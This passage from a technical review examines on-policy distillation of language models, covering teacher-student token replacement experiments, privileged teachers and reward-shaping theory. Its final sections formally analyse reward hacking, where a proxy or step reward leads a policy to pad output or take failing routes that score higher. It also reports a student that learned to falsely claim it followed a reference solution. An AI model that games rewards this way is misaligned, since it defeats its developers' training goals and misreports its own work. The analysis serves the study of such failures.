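The teacher could recover from most of these prefixes, but a single token from the teacher rarely helped the student do so. Whether that token was the teacher's most likely choice or a less likely one made no detectable difference. The teacher's advantage is unusually large on these ten problems, so the gains don't carry over to typical problems.

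The team then tried to predict which replacements would help. A classifier that combined all the features they tested reached an AUC of 0.554, which means it would rank a randomly chosen helpful replacement above a randomly chosen unhelpful one 55.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Part of this weakness must come from noise in the measurements. Each success rate is estimated from at most 16 continuations. With success near 10%, the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 11 points, roughly eight times the average gain. Many replacements were probably labelled helpful by chance, so even a good predictor would score poorly against these labels. The experiment shows that nobody could identify the decisive fork from these data, but it doesn't show that the teacher's scores lack the information needed to do so.

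### Replacing many tokens

In a second experiment, the teacher monitored each response as the student generated it. At each selected fork, the teacher's most probable token replaced the student's, and the student then continued until the next selected fork. This time the 200 problems were a random sample, with four responses to each.

| Forks replaced | Replacements per response | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
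| None | 0 | 28.4 |
| Random choice | 23 | 36.1 |
| Random choice | 103 | 52.0 |
| Random choice | 157 | 57.3 |
| Random choice, about 90% of forks | 408 | 74.5 |
| Teacher working alone | | 76.9 |

The student nearly reached the teacher's accuracy while still writing most of the text. Li, Hou and colleagues checked that the teacher wasn't just supplying the answer. Replacements stopped once the student began to state its answer, and when the team withdrew the teacher earlier, the gain was roughly proportional to the number of replacements made by then.

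The choice of forks mattered far more here than the one-token results would suggest. With 23 to 26 replacements per response, choosing the forks with the highest reverse KL beat random choice by 18.1 points, and choosing forks where the teacher gave the student's token a low probability beat it by 15.4. About 25 replacements chosen by either method helped roughly as much as 100 random ones.

A stricter rule replaced the student's token only when the teacher gave it a probability below 1 in 100,000. This raised accuracy to 38.4% with four replacements per response. Another rule replaced tokens at forks involving words such as "wait" and "actually", which often signal a change of mind. It reached 34.9% with 14 replacements per response, which was not significantly better than random choice, and made the responses 60% longer.

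The results of the two experiments are compatible. A replacement chosen by divergence raises accuracy by about one point on average, which is almost impossible to detect at a single fork but accumulates over 25 forks. The task in the second experiment was also easier, because the teacher could intervene before the student went wrong instead of having to correct a response that had already failed.

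Following the teacher can also hurt. On problems that the student had solved and the teacher had not, help from the teacher lowered accuracy from 31.2% to 18.8%. That group contained only 16 responses, so the drop from five correct answers to three could easily be due to chance.

### Disagreement over comments in code

In programming tasks, disagreements with the teacher over working code can be separated from those over comments and formatting. *Dense Supervision but Sparse Guidance* examines self-distillation on such tasks with a privileged teacher. In each failed response, the team found the position where student and teacher disagreed most. In 45 to 71% of cases, depending on the model, that position was in a comment, a description of a function or other text unrelated to the program's logic. The team judged the token there to be the main cause of the failure in only 1.1 to 8.9% of cases.

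*TISD* reports matching figures for three sizes of Qwen3. The position of greatest disagreement with the teacher accounted for 9 to 20% of a response's total divergence. A control that replaced only the token at that position with the teacher's repaired at most 1.7% of failures. The table shows what happened when a model rewrote everything after that position.

| What follows the prefix | 1.7B (%) | 4B (%) | 8B (%) |
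|---|---|---|---|
| Student's own token, then the student | 1.5 | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| Teacher's token, then the student | 1.5 | 5.0 | 9.9 |
| The teacher throughout | 7.9 | 10.5 | 13.3 |

With the 8-billion-parameter model, one token from the teacher recovered most of what the teacher could achieve by writing the whole continuation. Judging from the percentages, there were about 180 failed responses, so the comparison is between roughly 18 successes and 3. The difference is clear for this model, but there was almost no difference for the smaller ones.

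A token can matter without being wrong. A comment such as "sort by end time" has no effect when the program runs, but it commits the student to a method for the code that follows. This would explain why replacing the token and keeping the rest of the code repairs almost nothing, while replacing it and regenerating what follows sometimes works.

In the same experiment with the 8-billion-parameter model, the new continuations averaged 2.37 times as much reverse KL per token as the originals. The originals had all failed, so the student succeeded more often on the new path even though it agreed with the teacher less.

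*TISD* uses this replacement for training. In failed responses, it inserts the teacher's token at the point of greatest disagreement, lets the student rewrite the rest and distils on the result. Average programming accuracy over three models rose from 49.2% with SDPO, the method it builds on, to 50.4%. It is evidently easier to steer a response to a better solution during an experiment than to teach the student to find that solution itself.

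### Comparing the teacher's update with the ideal one

Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, asked at each token whether the teacher pushes the student toward success. Let $P(c,v)$ be the student's chance of a correct answer if it writes $v$ after prefix $c$ and then continues on its own, and let $\bar P(c)$ be the average of this chance over the student's own choices. The student computes a raw score, or logit, for each token before converting the scores to probabilities. The change in logits that raises success fastest at this prefix is proportional to

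$$\pi_S(v\mid c)\,\big(P(c,v)-\bar P(c)\big).$$

The local reverse KL update has the same form, with the teacher's preference in place of success:

$$-\,\pi_S(v\mid c)\,\Big(\ln\frac{\pi_S(v\mid c)}{\pi_T(v\mid c)}-d(c)\Big).$$

Their *gradient alignment score* is the cosine of the angle between these two updates. It is 1 if the updates point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Suppose the student in the arithmetic example goes on to succeed 90% of the time after "multiply", 10% after "add" and 70% after "check".

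| Next token | Change that raises success | Change toward the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| multiply | +0.17 | +0.39 |
| add | −0.18 | −0.43 |
| check | +0.01 | +0.03 |

The score is almost exactly 1, so no direction is better at this prefix than copying the teacher. The score would be negative if the student usually went wrong after "multiply" and recovered after "add".

Estimating $P(c,v)$ takes a lot of compute. For each question, the team ran the student from many prefixes, a total of 45,000 to 200,000 rollouts. This limited them to students of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and mostly to reading comprehension and multiple-choice questions with short reasoning. They compared eight teachers. Three were larger models, and five were the student itself with a worked solution in its prompt.

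On the reading questions, the average score was about 0.03 for both students, with a standard deviation of 0.83 to 0.91. The teacher's update pointed toward success at just over half of the positions. Alignment tended to be better where divergence was greater, but the correlation averaged only 0.01 to 0.03 across the teachers. The team notes that disagreement seems necessary for useful guidance but is a poor sign that the guidance is right.

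The scores were higher on failed responses than on successful ones, averaging 0.058 against 0.001 for the larger student on reading questions. The direction was the same for the smaller student and for the multiple-choice questions, though one of the four differences was not statistically significant. Four competition mathematics problems with much longer reasoning showed a similar pattern, at least at the positions where the choice of token mattered most. This supports the finding in *TISD* that failed responses can be worth training on, and it makes sense that a student already reasoning correctly has less to gain from advice.

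As in the one-token experiment, noise probably makes the teacher look less useful than it is. Some estimates of $P(c,v)$ come from as few as 20 continuations. At a position with only two eligible tokens, the score is close to either 1 or −1, and small errors in the estimates can flip its sign. These flips pull the average toward zero. When the team gave more weight to positions where success depended strongly on the choice of token, the average on failed responses rose to between 0.09 and 0.12.

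They also calculated that if a developer could use only the positions with a positive score, the average signal, weighted in the same way, would be about 10 to 15 times as strong. Some of this increase is automatic, since removing all the negative values from an average always raises it.

The same paper shows that, under some simplifying assumptions, Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO without its correction for response length, follows the ideal update on average. Training on outcome rewards therefore moves the model in the right direction on average, but it needs many rollouts to do so reliably. The teacher's scores are available immediately, but on this evidence they agree with the ideal update only slightly more often than not.

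A slight tendency can still be enough for training. Suppose each position contributes 0.03 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.87. If the contributions were independent, their expected total would exceed its standard deviation after about 840 positions, fewer than many single responses contain. This is only a rough guide, because real contributions differ in size and are correlated within a response. But it helps explain how a signal that is close to useless at any one token can improve a student over thousands of them, just as many small replacements did in the experiments by Li, Hou and colleagues. A developer can use the divergence quite effectively to choose where to make a limited number of corrections, but it is much worse for finding the one step that decided a particular answer.

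The students in these experiments had at most 14 billion parameters, and none was an agent working over many turns. A long task may depend on a few decisions that the student can't undo, in which case a good average over many tokens would be less reassuring.

### Agreement can rise while accuracy stalls

Li, Hou and colleagues also tracked students through ordinary OPD to see which of the teacher's preferences they learned, scoring the same original responses with each saved version of the student. By the end of training, the 1.7-billion-parameter student's top-ranked token matched the teacher's at 35.5% of the original forks. New disagreements had appeared elsewhere, equal in number to 12.9% of the original forks.

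The model pairs also included Llama and Gemma models. Agreement rose fairly smoothly in all of the pairs, but in some runs accuracy levelled off or fell while the student kept resolving forks.

One possible reason is that agreement on the most probable token does not measure how much probability the student gives it. In the Llama and Gemma runs, and in one on following instructions, the student's predictions became less certain even where it already agreed with the teacher. If the student's probability for the right token falls from 0.99 to 0.98 at a hundred positions where any error would make it fail, its chance of getting them all right drops from 37% to 13%, even though its most probable token still matches the teacher's at every position. The team suspects that training makes useful corrections but also makes the student's choices elsewhere less stable, and has not tested a method that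 would prevent this.

The student also failed to learn some of the most valuable corrections. At forks where the teacher's top token was not among the student's 16 most likely tokens, a single replacement gave a larger gain than elsewhere, 5.27 points in the experiment on failed responses. Training resolved only 14.6% of these forks, compared with 37.0% of the others. The loss covered only those 16 tokens, so it never directly raised the probability of the teacher's top token at these forks.

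After training, replacing tokens to which the teacher gave very low probability still raised accuracy substantially. But at an early checkpoint, replacing the forks that training had newly created gave only 44.9% accuracy, against 51.0% for a similar number of random replacements.

*Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) questions whether the student's gains come from corrected errors. A teacher that had received additional reinforcement learning improved the student even when training used only problems the teacher failed. A teacher trained with the same recipe as the student brought no improvement, even on problems it always solved. For a given teacher, problems that the teacher and student both got wrong were slightly more useful than problems they both got right. The paper proposes that the student learns the teacher's pattern of certainty and uncertainty. If so, a teacher can help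 without solving any of the training problems, and a developer can't judge its value by checking whether its preferred tokens lead to correct answers on them.

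## Why a teacher's good move can be a bad move for the student

In the experiment by Li, Hou and colleagues, the student's failed responses gained far more from a full continuation by the teacher than from a single token. A teacher's choice often works only because the teacher can continue correctly from there. If the student can't, copying the choice can lower its chance of success.

### The value of a move depends on who continues

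The teacher's advantage, defined earlier, assumes that the teacher writes everything after a token. Any other policy $\pi$ can take the teacher's place in that definition, and the action $a$ can also be a step of reasoning or an agent's whole turn. As before, $Q$ is the expected reward after the action and $V$ the expected reward before it, now with $\pi$ continuing in both cases:

$$A^{\pi}(c,a)=Q^{\pi}(c,a)-V^{\pi}(c).$$

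Suppose there are two possible moves, A and B. The teacher usually plays A and the student usually plays B.

| Policy | Success after A | Success after B | Chance of playing A | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.87 |
| Student | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.42 |
| Student that copies only the teacher's choice | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.14 |

The advantage of A is +0.03 under the teacher and −0.32 under the student. Choosing A therefore helps the teacher, but a student that learns to make the same choice reduces its success rate by two thirds.

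Distillation also trains the student on what comes after A, so the drop in success may not last. If all the student's numbers in the table moved linearly toward the teacher's at the same rate, its success would dip by less than 0.001 and then rise to 0.87. But the student may learn to choose A without learning how to continue from it. Once it has fully copied the choice, it must close about 38% of the gap in finishing ability to get back to 0.42. A small student could easily get stuck before then, because the continuation may involve hundreds of decisions, while the choice is only one.

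*When to Follow the Teacher* makes the same point about moves that only the teacher can finish. It also covers the reverse case, where the student has a solution that works but distillation discourages it because the teacher would have solved the problem differently. The paper also shows that local forward KL training can lower the reward even when the teacher is stronger. This is consistent with the earlier finding that a small forward KL step toward a better teacher helps, because that finding was about complete responses, where each step adds A together with the teacher's way of finishing it.

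### Letting the student play on

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher–Student Gaps Are Not Enough*, measured how often this happens to agents in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The teacher was Qwen3-32B and the student was Qwen3-1.7B. The researchers sampled turns in the student's own episodes where the teacher proposed a different, legal action, and restored the environment to each of those turns. The student then played on five times after its own action and five times after the teacher's, and the teacher played on five times after its own proposal.

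They measured the gap between the models as the average absolute log-ratio over a turn's tokens and compared the largest fifth of gaps with the smallest fifth. In the table, "succeeds" means at least three successes in five trials and "fails" means at most one.

| What happened | ScienceWorld | WebShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gap: student succeeds after either action | 2 of 172 | 7 of 73 | 5.4% |
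| Large gap: student fails after its own action, succeeds after the teacher's (rescue) | 9 of 172 | 9 of 73 | 8.8% |
| Large gap: student succeeds after its own action, fails after the teacher's (harm) | 4 of 172 | 14 of 73 | 10.8% |
| Large gap: only the teacher can finish after the teacher's action | 26 of 172 | 19 of 73 | 20.6% |
| Small gap: the two actions lead to different outcomes in at least three of five pairs | 0 of 37 | 5 of 33 | 7.6% |

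The teacher's action rescued the student more often than it harmed it on ScienceWorld, but harmed it more often on WebShop. The averages weight the two benchmarks equally. Pooling the decisions instead gives 18 rescues and 18 harms.

I would not put much weight on the exact rates. With only 13 such decisions on one benchmark and 23 on the other, either imbalance could easily be due to chance. Five trials are also too few to classify a decision reliably. If the student would succeed 40% of the time after either action, and the trials were independent, a choice that made no difference would count as a harm 11% of the time and as a rescue equally often. The result for small gaps is weaker still, because a student that succeeds half the time after either action would meet that criterion in half of all cases. The team used matching random seeds for the two actions, which should reduce these errors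 somewhat. The study does show fairly well that a large gap doesn't guarantee the teacher's action will help this student.

The cases that only the teacher could finish resemble move A, but most of them on ScienceWorld did no damage. In at least 22 of the 26, the student had succeeded in no more than two of five trials after its own action either. The teacher's action didn't help the student in those cases because the student couldn't follow it up.

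### Weighting guidance by what the student achieves with it

Zhang, Liu and colleagues built a training method around the same comparison, called Outcome-Guided On-Policy Distillation (OG-OPD). It leaves the teacher's token scores as they are and changes how much each turn counts:

1. The student plays an episode, and the teacher scores every token the student wrote.
2. Each turn gets a weight equal to the first turn's gap divided by its own gap, up to a maximum of 1.2. Turns with large gaps therefore count for less per unit of disagreement, and no single turn dominates the update.
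3. The algorithm looks for turns where the gap is at least the median for the batch and has risen sharply since the previous turn. (The opening turn only has to meet the first condition.)
4. It checks up to two of these turns in order and picks the first at which the teacher proposes a different, legal action.
5. The environment returns to that turn, and the student plays on once from each action.
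6. If the student fails after its own action and succeeds after the teacher's, the weight of that turn rises to 1.5. Otherwise the weight stays the same.
7. The student trains on its original episode with these weights. It does not train on the teacher's proposal or on the extra episodes.

For example, if the gap is 0.2 at the first turn and 0.8 at the fifth, the fifth turn starts with a weight of 0.25. A successful test multiplies that weight by six.

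The test can raise a turn's weight but not lower it, so a turn where the teacher's action hurts the student keeps its weight. The test also uses only one pair of episodes, so some of the extra weight must come from luck. If a student succeeds 40% of the time after either action, 24% of independent tests would still appear to show the teacher's action rescuing the student.

The main competing method in the comparison, FutureBridge-OPD, comes from *Look Ahead Before You Distill* (2026). It also lets the student continue from the teacher's suggestion, but keeps the suggestion if the continuation moves toward text the teacher is likely to produce, whether or not the task succeeds. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs.

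| Training | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 27.0 |
| Plain OPD | 13.0 | 28.0 |
| FutureBridge-OPD | 12.8 | 38.7 |
| OG-OPD | 16.6 | 45.7 |
| OG-OPD, relative weights only (no step 3–6) | 3.8 | 32.0 |
| OG-OPD, extra weight without testing the outcome | 14.9 | 35.0 |
| OG-OPD, equal starting weights | 5.5 | 33.3 |
| Teacher | 28.2 | 48.0 |

On WebShop, plain OPD taught the student almost nothing, while OG-OPD brought it close to its teacher. Testing the outcome added 10.7 points there over raising the weights without a test, but only 1.7 points on ScienceWorld. This fits the earlier study, which found harms more often on WebShop, though two benchmarks are too few to establish the connection. The WebShop evaluation has only 100 tasks, so OG-OPD's lead over FutureBridge-OPD is seven tasks.

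In the ScienceWorld ablations, relative weights alone and the outcome test with equal starting weights each did much worse than plain OPD, yet oddly the two together did better. The outcome test with equal starting weights is plain OPD with extra weight on a few turns, and it's hard to see why that would cut success from 13.0% to 5.5%. I'd want an independent replication before trusting the explanation of why the method works.

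OG-OPD reached 56.3% on WebShop with a 4-billion-parameter student and an 8-billion-parameter teacher trained on each benchmark by reinforcement learning. Plain OPD reached 51.7%, and the best competing method reached 55.3%. The lead is smaller here, as one would expect if a more capable student can follow up more of its teacher's moves.

The extra episodes increased the time per training step by 42% on ScienceWorld (from 157 to 224 seconds) and by 48% on WebShop (from 67 to 100 seconds). All the methods trained for 200 steps, so they did not use equal compute. OG-OPD also needs an environment that can return to an earlier state. A simulated shop can do this, but an agent can't take back a real email and try another.

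### Measuring progress under a prover

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) addresses which policy should continue after a step in a different setting, where the steps being scored are parts of mathematical solutions. Earlier automated methods usually scored a step by the student's chance of success after it. That score mixes the quality of the step with that of everything before it. A step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a promising position can outscore one that raises it by 0.20 from a poor position.

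They score progress instead, as the change in the chance of success that a step brings about. They measure it under a separate policy $\mu$, the *prover*, and add it to the student's own prospects:

$$Q^{\pi_S}(c,a)+\alpha\,A^{\mu}(c,a).$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how much weight the prover gets. A process advantage verifier (PAV) is a model trained on the prover's rollouts to predict $A^{\mu}$, so that developers don't have to run the prover at every step.

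The student is useless as its own prover because ordinary reinforcement learning on outcomes already estimates the student's advantages, and adding them again only makes the update larger. A very weak prover fails from almost everywhere, so it gives nearly every step a score of zero. A very strong prover can solve the problem equally well before and after the student restates the question, and the same is true of many of the student's mistakes, so it gives these steps a score of zero too.

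A good prover has to react differently to the student's good and bad steps, and its advantages should also correlate with the student's. Setlur and colleagues call such a prover complementary. One way to get one is to let the student make $K$ attempts and count a success if any attempt is right. A chance of success $p$ then becomes $1-(1-p)^K$. Suppose the student succeeds 10% of the time after one step and 20% after another:

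| Attempts | Success after the first step | Success after the second step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The better step is easier to recognise with four attempts, but almost impossible to recognise with 32. A prover can be weaker than the student, as long as it can distinguish between the student's steps.

In experiments with Gemma 2 models, reinforcement learning with PAVs was 5 to 6 times as sample-efficient as training with an outcome reward model, and accuracy was more than 6% higher. Earlier automated process rewards had typically added only 1–2%. PAV rewards are dense, like a teacher's log-ratios, but they come from measured outcomes.

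Progress scores can still favor the wrong move. With the teacher from the first table as the prover, A gets a progress score of +0.03 and B gets −0.27, even though B is the better move for this student. The student's own term corrects the order if $\alpha$ is small. At $\alpha=1$ the combined scores are 0.13 for A and 0.23 for B, but A scores higher once $\alpha$ exceeds about 1.33. This is why the correlation between the prover's progress scores and the student's advantages matters.

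### Teachers that can see the solution

The same problem is extreme with a privileged teacher, which can continue from its move partly because it has a solution or an error log that the student never sees.

Suppose the answer to a problem is either 11 or 21, and the student can't tell which without doing the calculation. The teacher sees the answer, so it writes the right number immediately with probability 0.98 and starts the calculation with probability 0.02. Across many problems, half with each answer, the student's best imitation is to write 11 with probability 0.49, write 21 with probability 0.49, and calculate with probability 0.02. If the student calculates correctly nine times in ten, this imitation succeeds about 51% of the time, while always calculating would succeed 90% of the time.

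Feng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *PAST*, prove the general rule for forward KL. Let $q_z$ be the teacher's next-token distribution at a given prefix when the hidden information is $z$, and let $\bar q$ be its average over everything $z$ might be, given that prefix. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[D_{\text{KL}}(q_z\,\|\,\pi_S)\big]=\mathbb{E}_z\big[D_{\text{KL}}(q_z\,\|\,\bar q)\big]+D_{\text{KL}}(\bar q\,\|\,\pi_S).$$

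No student can reduce the first term on the right, which is 0.68 nats in the example. Training can reduce only the second term, by moving the student toward $\bar q$.

The average $\bar q$ can lose everything that made the teacher successful. Feng and colleagues construct a problem in which the teacher always succeeds by using a token from later in the student's own response, yet $\bar q$ equals the student's existing distribution at every prefix. Perfect distillation therefore changes nothing, and with ten tokens the student still succeeds only once in 512 attempts. But they also prove that the teacher's benefit survives the averaging if its preferences, averaged over the hidden information, favour tokens with a positive advantage under the student.

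The PAST training method tries to create such a teacher. The teacher sees the student's complete response as well as the solution. It learns to match the student's probabilities on correct responses and uses reinforcement learning to find successful continuations of failed ones, with a penalty for straying from what the student might write. A 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 48.4% on three sets of competition problems after this training, compared with 42.8% after ordinary self-distillation, 40.5% after GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and 38.6% before any training. Ordinary self-distillation beat GRPO, so privileged teachers can help even without PAST's extra training.

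A teacher that knows the answer can weaken habits that matter only to a model that doesn't. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of self-distillation, describes how privileged teachers write fewer words such as "wait" and "maybe" and push students to drop them too. Rechecking the working has little value when the solution is in the prompt, but the student may need to do it to find its mistake. The review attributes the problem to the kind of information the teacher gets, not to self-distillation as such. *DemoPSD* (2026) cites an analysis by Yang and colleagues in which the useful part of the teacher's signal dominates early in training. Later, the part that depends on hidden information takes over, and the student starts to associate particular prompts with particular answers.

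### How much of the privileged teacher's success the student can use

*TISD* repeated the intervention from its programming experiments, described in the previous section, on 553 failed answers to undergraduate science questions. The teacher, which could see a correct response to the same question, succeeded 93.5% of the time when it took over at the point where it disagreed most with the student. Having the teacher supply only one token there before the student continued raised success to 39.4%, from 24.4% when the student kept its own token. The 93.5% is weak evidence of how well the teacher reasoned, because the questions are multiple-choice and its prompt probably contained the right option.

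The best place to intervene also depended on which model continued the program. On 181 failed programs by an 8-billion-parameter model, the teacher succeeded most often when it took over at the first position where the two models' top choices differed (17.1%, against 13.3% at the greatest disagreement). The student succeeded more often when given a teacher's token at the greatest disagreement (9.9%) than at the first difference (6.1%). Each gap amounts to only seven programs, but the pattern fits the idea that a good place for the teacher to continue from isn't always a good one for the student.

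*TISD* also tested trajectory-refined distillation, in which the privileged teacher rewrites the whole response instead of leaving the rest to the student. In one run on biology questions, the student's accuracy with this method fell from 64.8% to zero within 75 steps, while its responses grew from 282 tokens to the limit of 8,192. The student had learned to write as if it were copying from a solution, and one response about protein stability consisted mostly of claims that it followed a "reference solution", although the question came without one. *TISD* avoided the collapse, but on the science questions it beat SDPO by an average of only 0.8 points after the same number of steps and 0.3 after the same training time.

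### Specialising and forgetting

A privileged teacher can also raise success on the training task at the expense of other tasks. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, compared SDPO with GRPO after training on mathematics alone:

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 32.7 | 44.7 | 56.4 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 62.9 | 62.8 | 58.7 |
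| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 81.6 | 80.8 | 74.5 |

The students then trained on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. By the end, the SDPO student's mathematics score had fallen back to 34.4, and its tool-use score was 9.9, down from 48.9 before any training. The GRPO student finished above its starting point in every category.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues' theoretical explanation is that a teacher with one particular solution in its prompt gives more probability to that solution than to others that are just as good. Suppose a model writes each of two correct solutions with probability 0.2 and fails otherwise. The smallest change that raises its success rate to 80% doubles both probabilities, and has a KL divergence from the original model of 0.33 nats. A teacher with the first solution in its prompt might instead lead the student to probabilities of 0.7 and 0.1, which gives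 the same success rate but a divergence of 0.59 nats. They prove that this extra divergence is never negative, and combine the result with earlier evidence that models forget more the further they move from their starting point.

The theorem compares the privileged teacher's target with an ideal policy, not with what GRPO learns in practice, and the two methods differ in more than hidden information. Forgetting wasn't universal: SDPO training on science raised the ZebraLogic score from 81.6 to 89.8. How the teacher changes during training also matters a lot. When the teacher's weights moved 5% of the way toward the student's at every step, the AIME score after mathematics training was 34.4. Updating the teacher by a comparable amount every ten steps and freezing it in between raised that score to 55.0.

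## When a dense reward preserves the goal: the theory of reward shaping

A score can be useful for comparing single steps but still favour the wrong behaviour when applied over a whole task. Two definitions make this precise for any step reward $r(c,a)$, whether it comes from a teacher, a trained scoring model or a programmer.

A step reward is *locally informative* for a policy $\pi$ if it tends to be higher for steps that raise the policy's chance of success. The advantage $A^\pi(c,a)$ averages to zero over the policy's own choices at each prefix, so the condition is

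$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r(c_t,a_t)\,A^\pi(c_t,a_t)\Big]>0.$$

A step reward is *globally misaligned* if no policy that maximises its expected total over a rollout also maximises the success rate $J(\pi)$.

A reward can be locally informative even if the policy that maximizes it always fails. Suppose a model can choose a direct method, which takes five steps and always works, or a roundabout method, which takes twelve steps and always fails. Each direct step scores 0.8 and each roundabout step 0.6. If the model picks each method half the time, the first step of the direct method has an advantage of +0.5 and that of the roundabout method −0.5. Later steps can't change the outcome, so they contribute nothing to the sum in the definition. The sum averages 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the reward is locally informative. But the direct method earns a total of 5 × 0.8 = 4.0 and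 the roundabout method earns 12 × 0.6 = 7.2, so the policy with the highest total reward always fails.

Which method wins depends on how much credit each step gets for later scores. If each step gets credit only for its own score, the direct method wins by 0.8 to 0.6. The two methods tie at a discount factor of about 0.78, and the roundabout method earns more at higher values. In their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note that developers commonly set the factor to 1 for language models because responses have finite length. Averaging the scores instead of adding them would fix this example, but it would let filler dilute earlier mistakes, as in the formula from Wang, Wang and colleagues.

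### Three definitions of a bad proxy

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Under this definition, a proxy is *unhackable* if raising its expected total can never lower the expected true reward. Every globally misaligned reward is hackable, because moving from the most successful policy to the one with the highest proxy total raises that total but lowers success.

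A proxy can also be hackable without being globally misaligned. Suppose there are three possible responses:

| Response | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 1 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Bad | 0 | 0 |

The proxy ranks the responses correctly, and the best policy is the same under both rewards. But raising the proxy reward can still lower the true reward. A model that always writes the mediocre response earns a true reward of 0.5 and a proxy reward of 0.4. If it switches to writing the excellent response 45% of the time and the bad one otherwise, its proxy reward rises to 0.45 while its true reward falls to 0.45.

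Such cases are almost unavoidable because the expected total of any reward is linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state. If a policy gives every action some probability, some small change in those frequencies raises one total and lowers the other, unless the two rewards rank policies identically or one reward is constant. Skalse and colleagues therefore find that, over all policies that can choose at random, a proxy can be unhackable only in such trivial cases. More interesting unhackable pairs exist if the policy has to pick one of a few options with certainty. For example, the proxy in the table is unhackable for a model that always writes the same response.

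*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, calls this definition too restrictive, since it leaves only rescaled versions of the true reward as acceptable proxies. In their alternative, the proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and it is hackable if its best policy does worse than the reference. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes the second condition as

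$$J_r(\pi^*_{\tilde r})<J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r$ is the true reward and $\pi^*_{\tilde r}$ is the best policy for the proxy $\tilde r$. The correlation requirement excludes absurd proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed.

The example with two methods also meets this definition. The reference model picks each method half the time and succeeds half the time. Success is counted as a reward of 1 on the last step of a correct solution, and over all the steps the reference model takes, the step score has a correlation of about 0.39 with this reward. However, the policy that maximizes the step score never succeeds.

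Global misalignment, which lies between the two published definitions, is the right concept for asking where training would end if it fully maximised the reward. Training usually stops well before that, so the stricter condition from Skalse and colleagues also matters. In the example from Agrawal and colleagues' analysis, success fell during much of the move toward a better teacher.

### The bicycle and the potential

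Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. Shaping means adding rewards along the way to speed up learning. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) recount in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that an apparently reasonable shaping reward made the program ride in a loop, collecting the reward again and again. A reward for getting closer to the goal can cause this if there is no matching penalty for moving away, because the program gets closer during part of every lap.

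Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids the problem. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, and adds a reward for the change in potential at every step:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor of the task. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares the potential to the height of a landscape. When $\gamma=1$, an agent gains by going uphill and loses the same amount on the way down, so a lap that ends where it started earns nothing.

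The proof that this leaves the best policy unchanged takes one line. Over a rollout $s_0,s_1,\dots,s_T$, the added rewards come to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Every intermediate potential appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. If the potential is zero at every final state, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and no action can change the starting state. Shaping therefore changes the expected total of every policy by the same amount. It preserves the ranking of all policies, including which one is best. (If a task never ends, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ still shrinks to zero as long as $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded.)

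Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any change other than rescaling the reward or adding a difference of potentials can make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Designers often have such knowledge. For instance, lowering the score of an action that is already a mistake can't make it the best choice, even if the change isn't a difference of potentials. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the changes that preserve a given task's optimal policies.

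A designer may not know how to express advice as a potential. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed learning a potential from arbitrary advice, such as a point for every move right or down on a 20 × 20 grid with the goal at the bottom right, and claimed that this preserved the best policy. Behboudian and colleagues showed that the method could change the best policy, and that once they corrected it, good advice no longer sped up learning. Their own method steers the agent toward the advice at first and gradually reduces this influence to zero. In their experiments, the agent learned faster with useful advice and still reached the best policy when the advice was misleading.

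### Padding instead of loops

A language model can't return to an earlier state as the bicycle did, because every token makes the prefix longer. Even an agent that opens and closes the same drawer ends up with a longer prefix. But the model can still vary the number of steps up to the length limit, so it can collect extra reward by padding its output instead of looping.

In text, each prefix has only one possible history, so one can define its potential as the sum of the step rewards given on the way to it. Any step reward is then a difference of potentials. In the example with two methods, this potential reaches 4.0 at the end of the direct solution and 7.2 at the end of the roundabout failure. Writing a reward as a difference of potentials is therefore not enough to protect the goal, which is why the theorem also requires the potential to be zero at every ending.

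For text, an added step reward preserves the ranking of policies for every possible outcome reward exactly when its total is the same for all complete responses to the same prompt. If the totals for two responses differ by 3.2, as they do here, the step reward can outweigh an outcome reward that favors the response with the lower total by less than 3.2.

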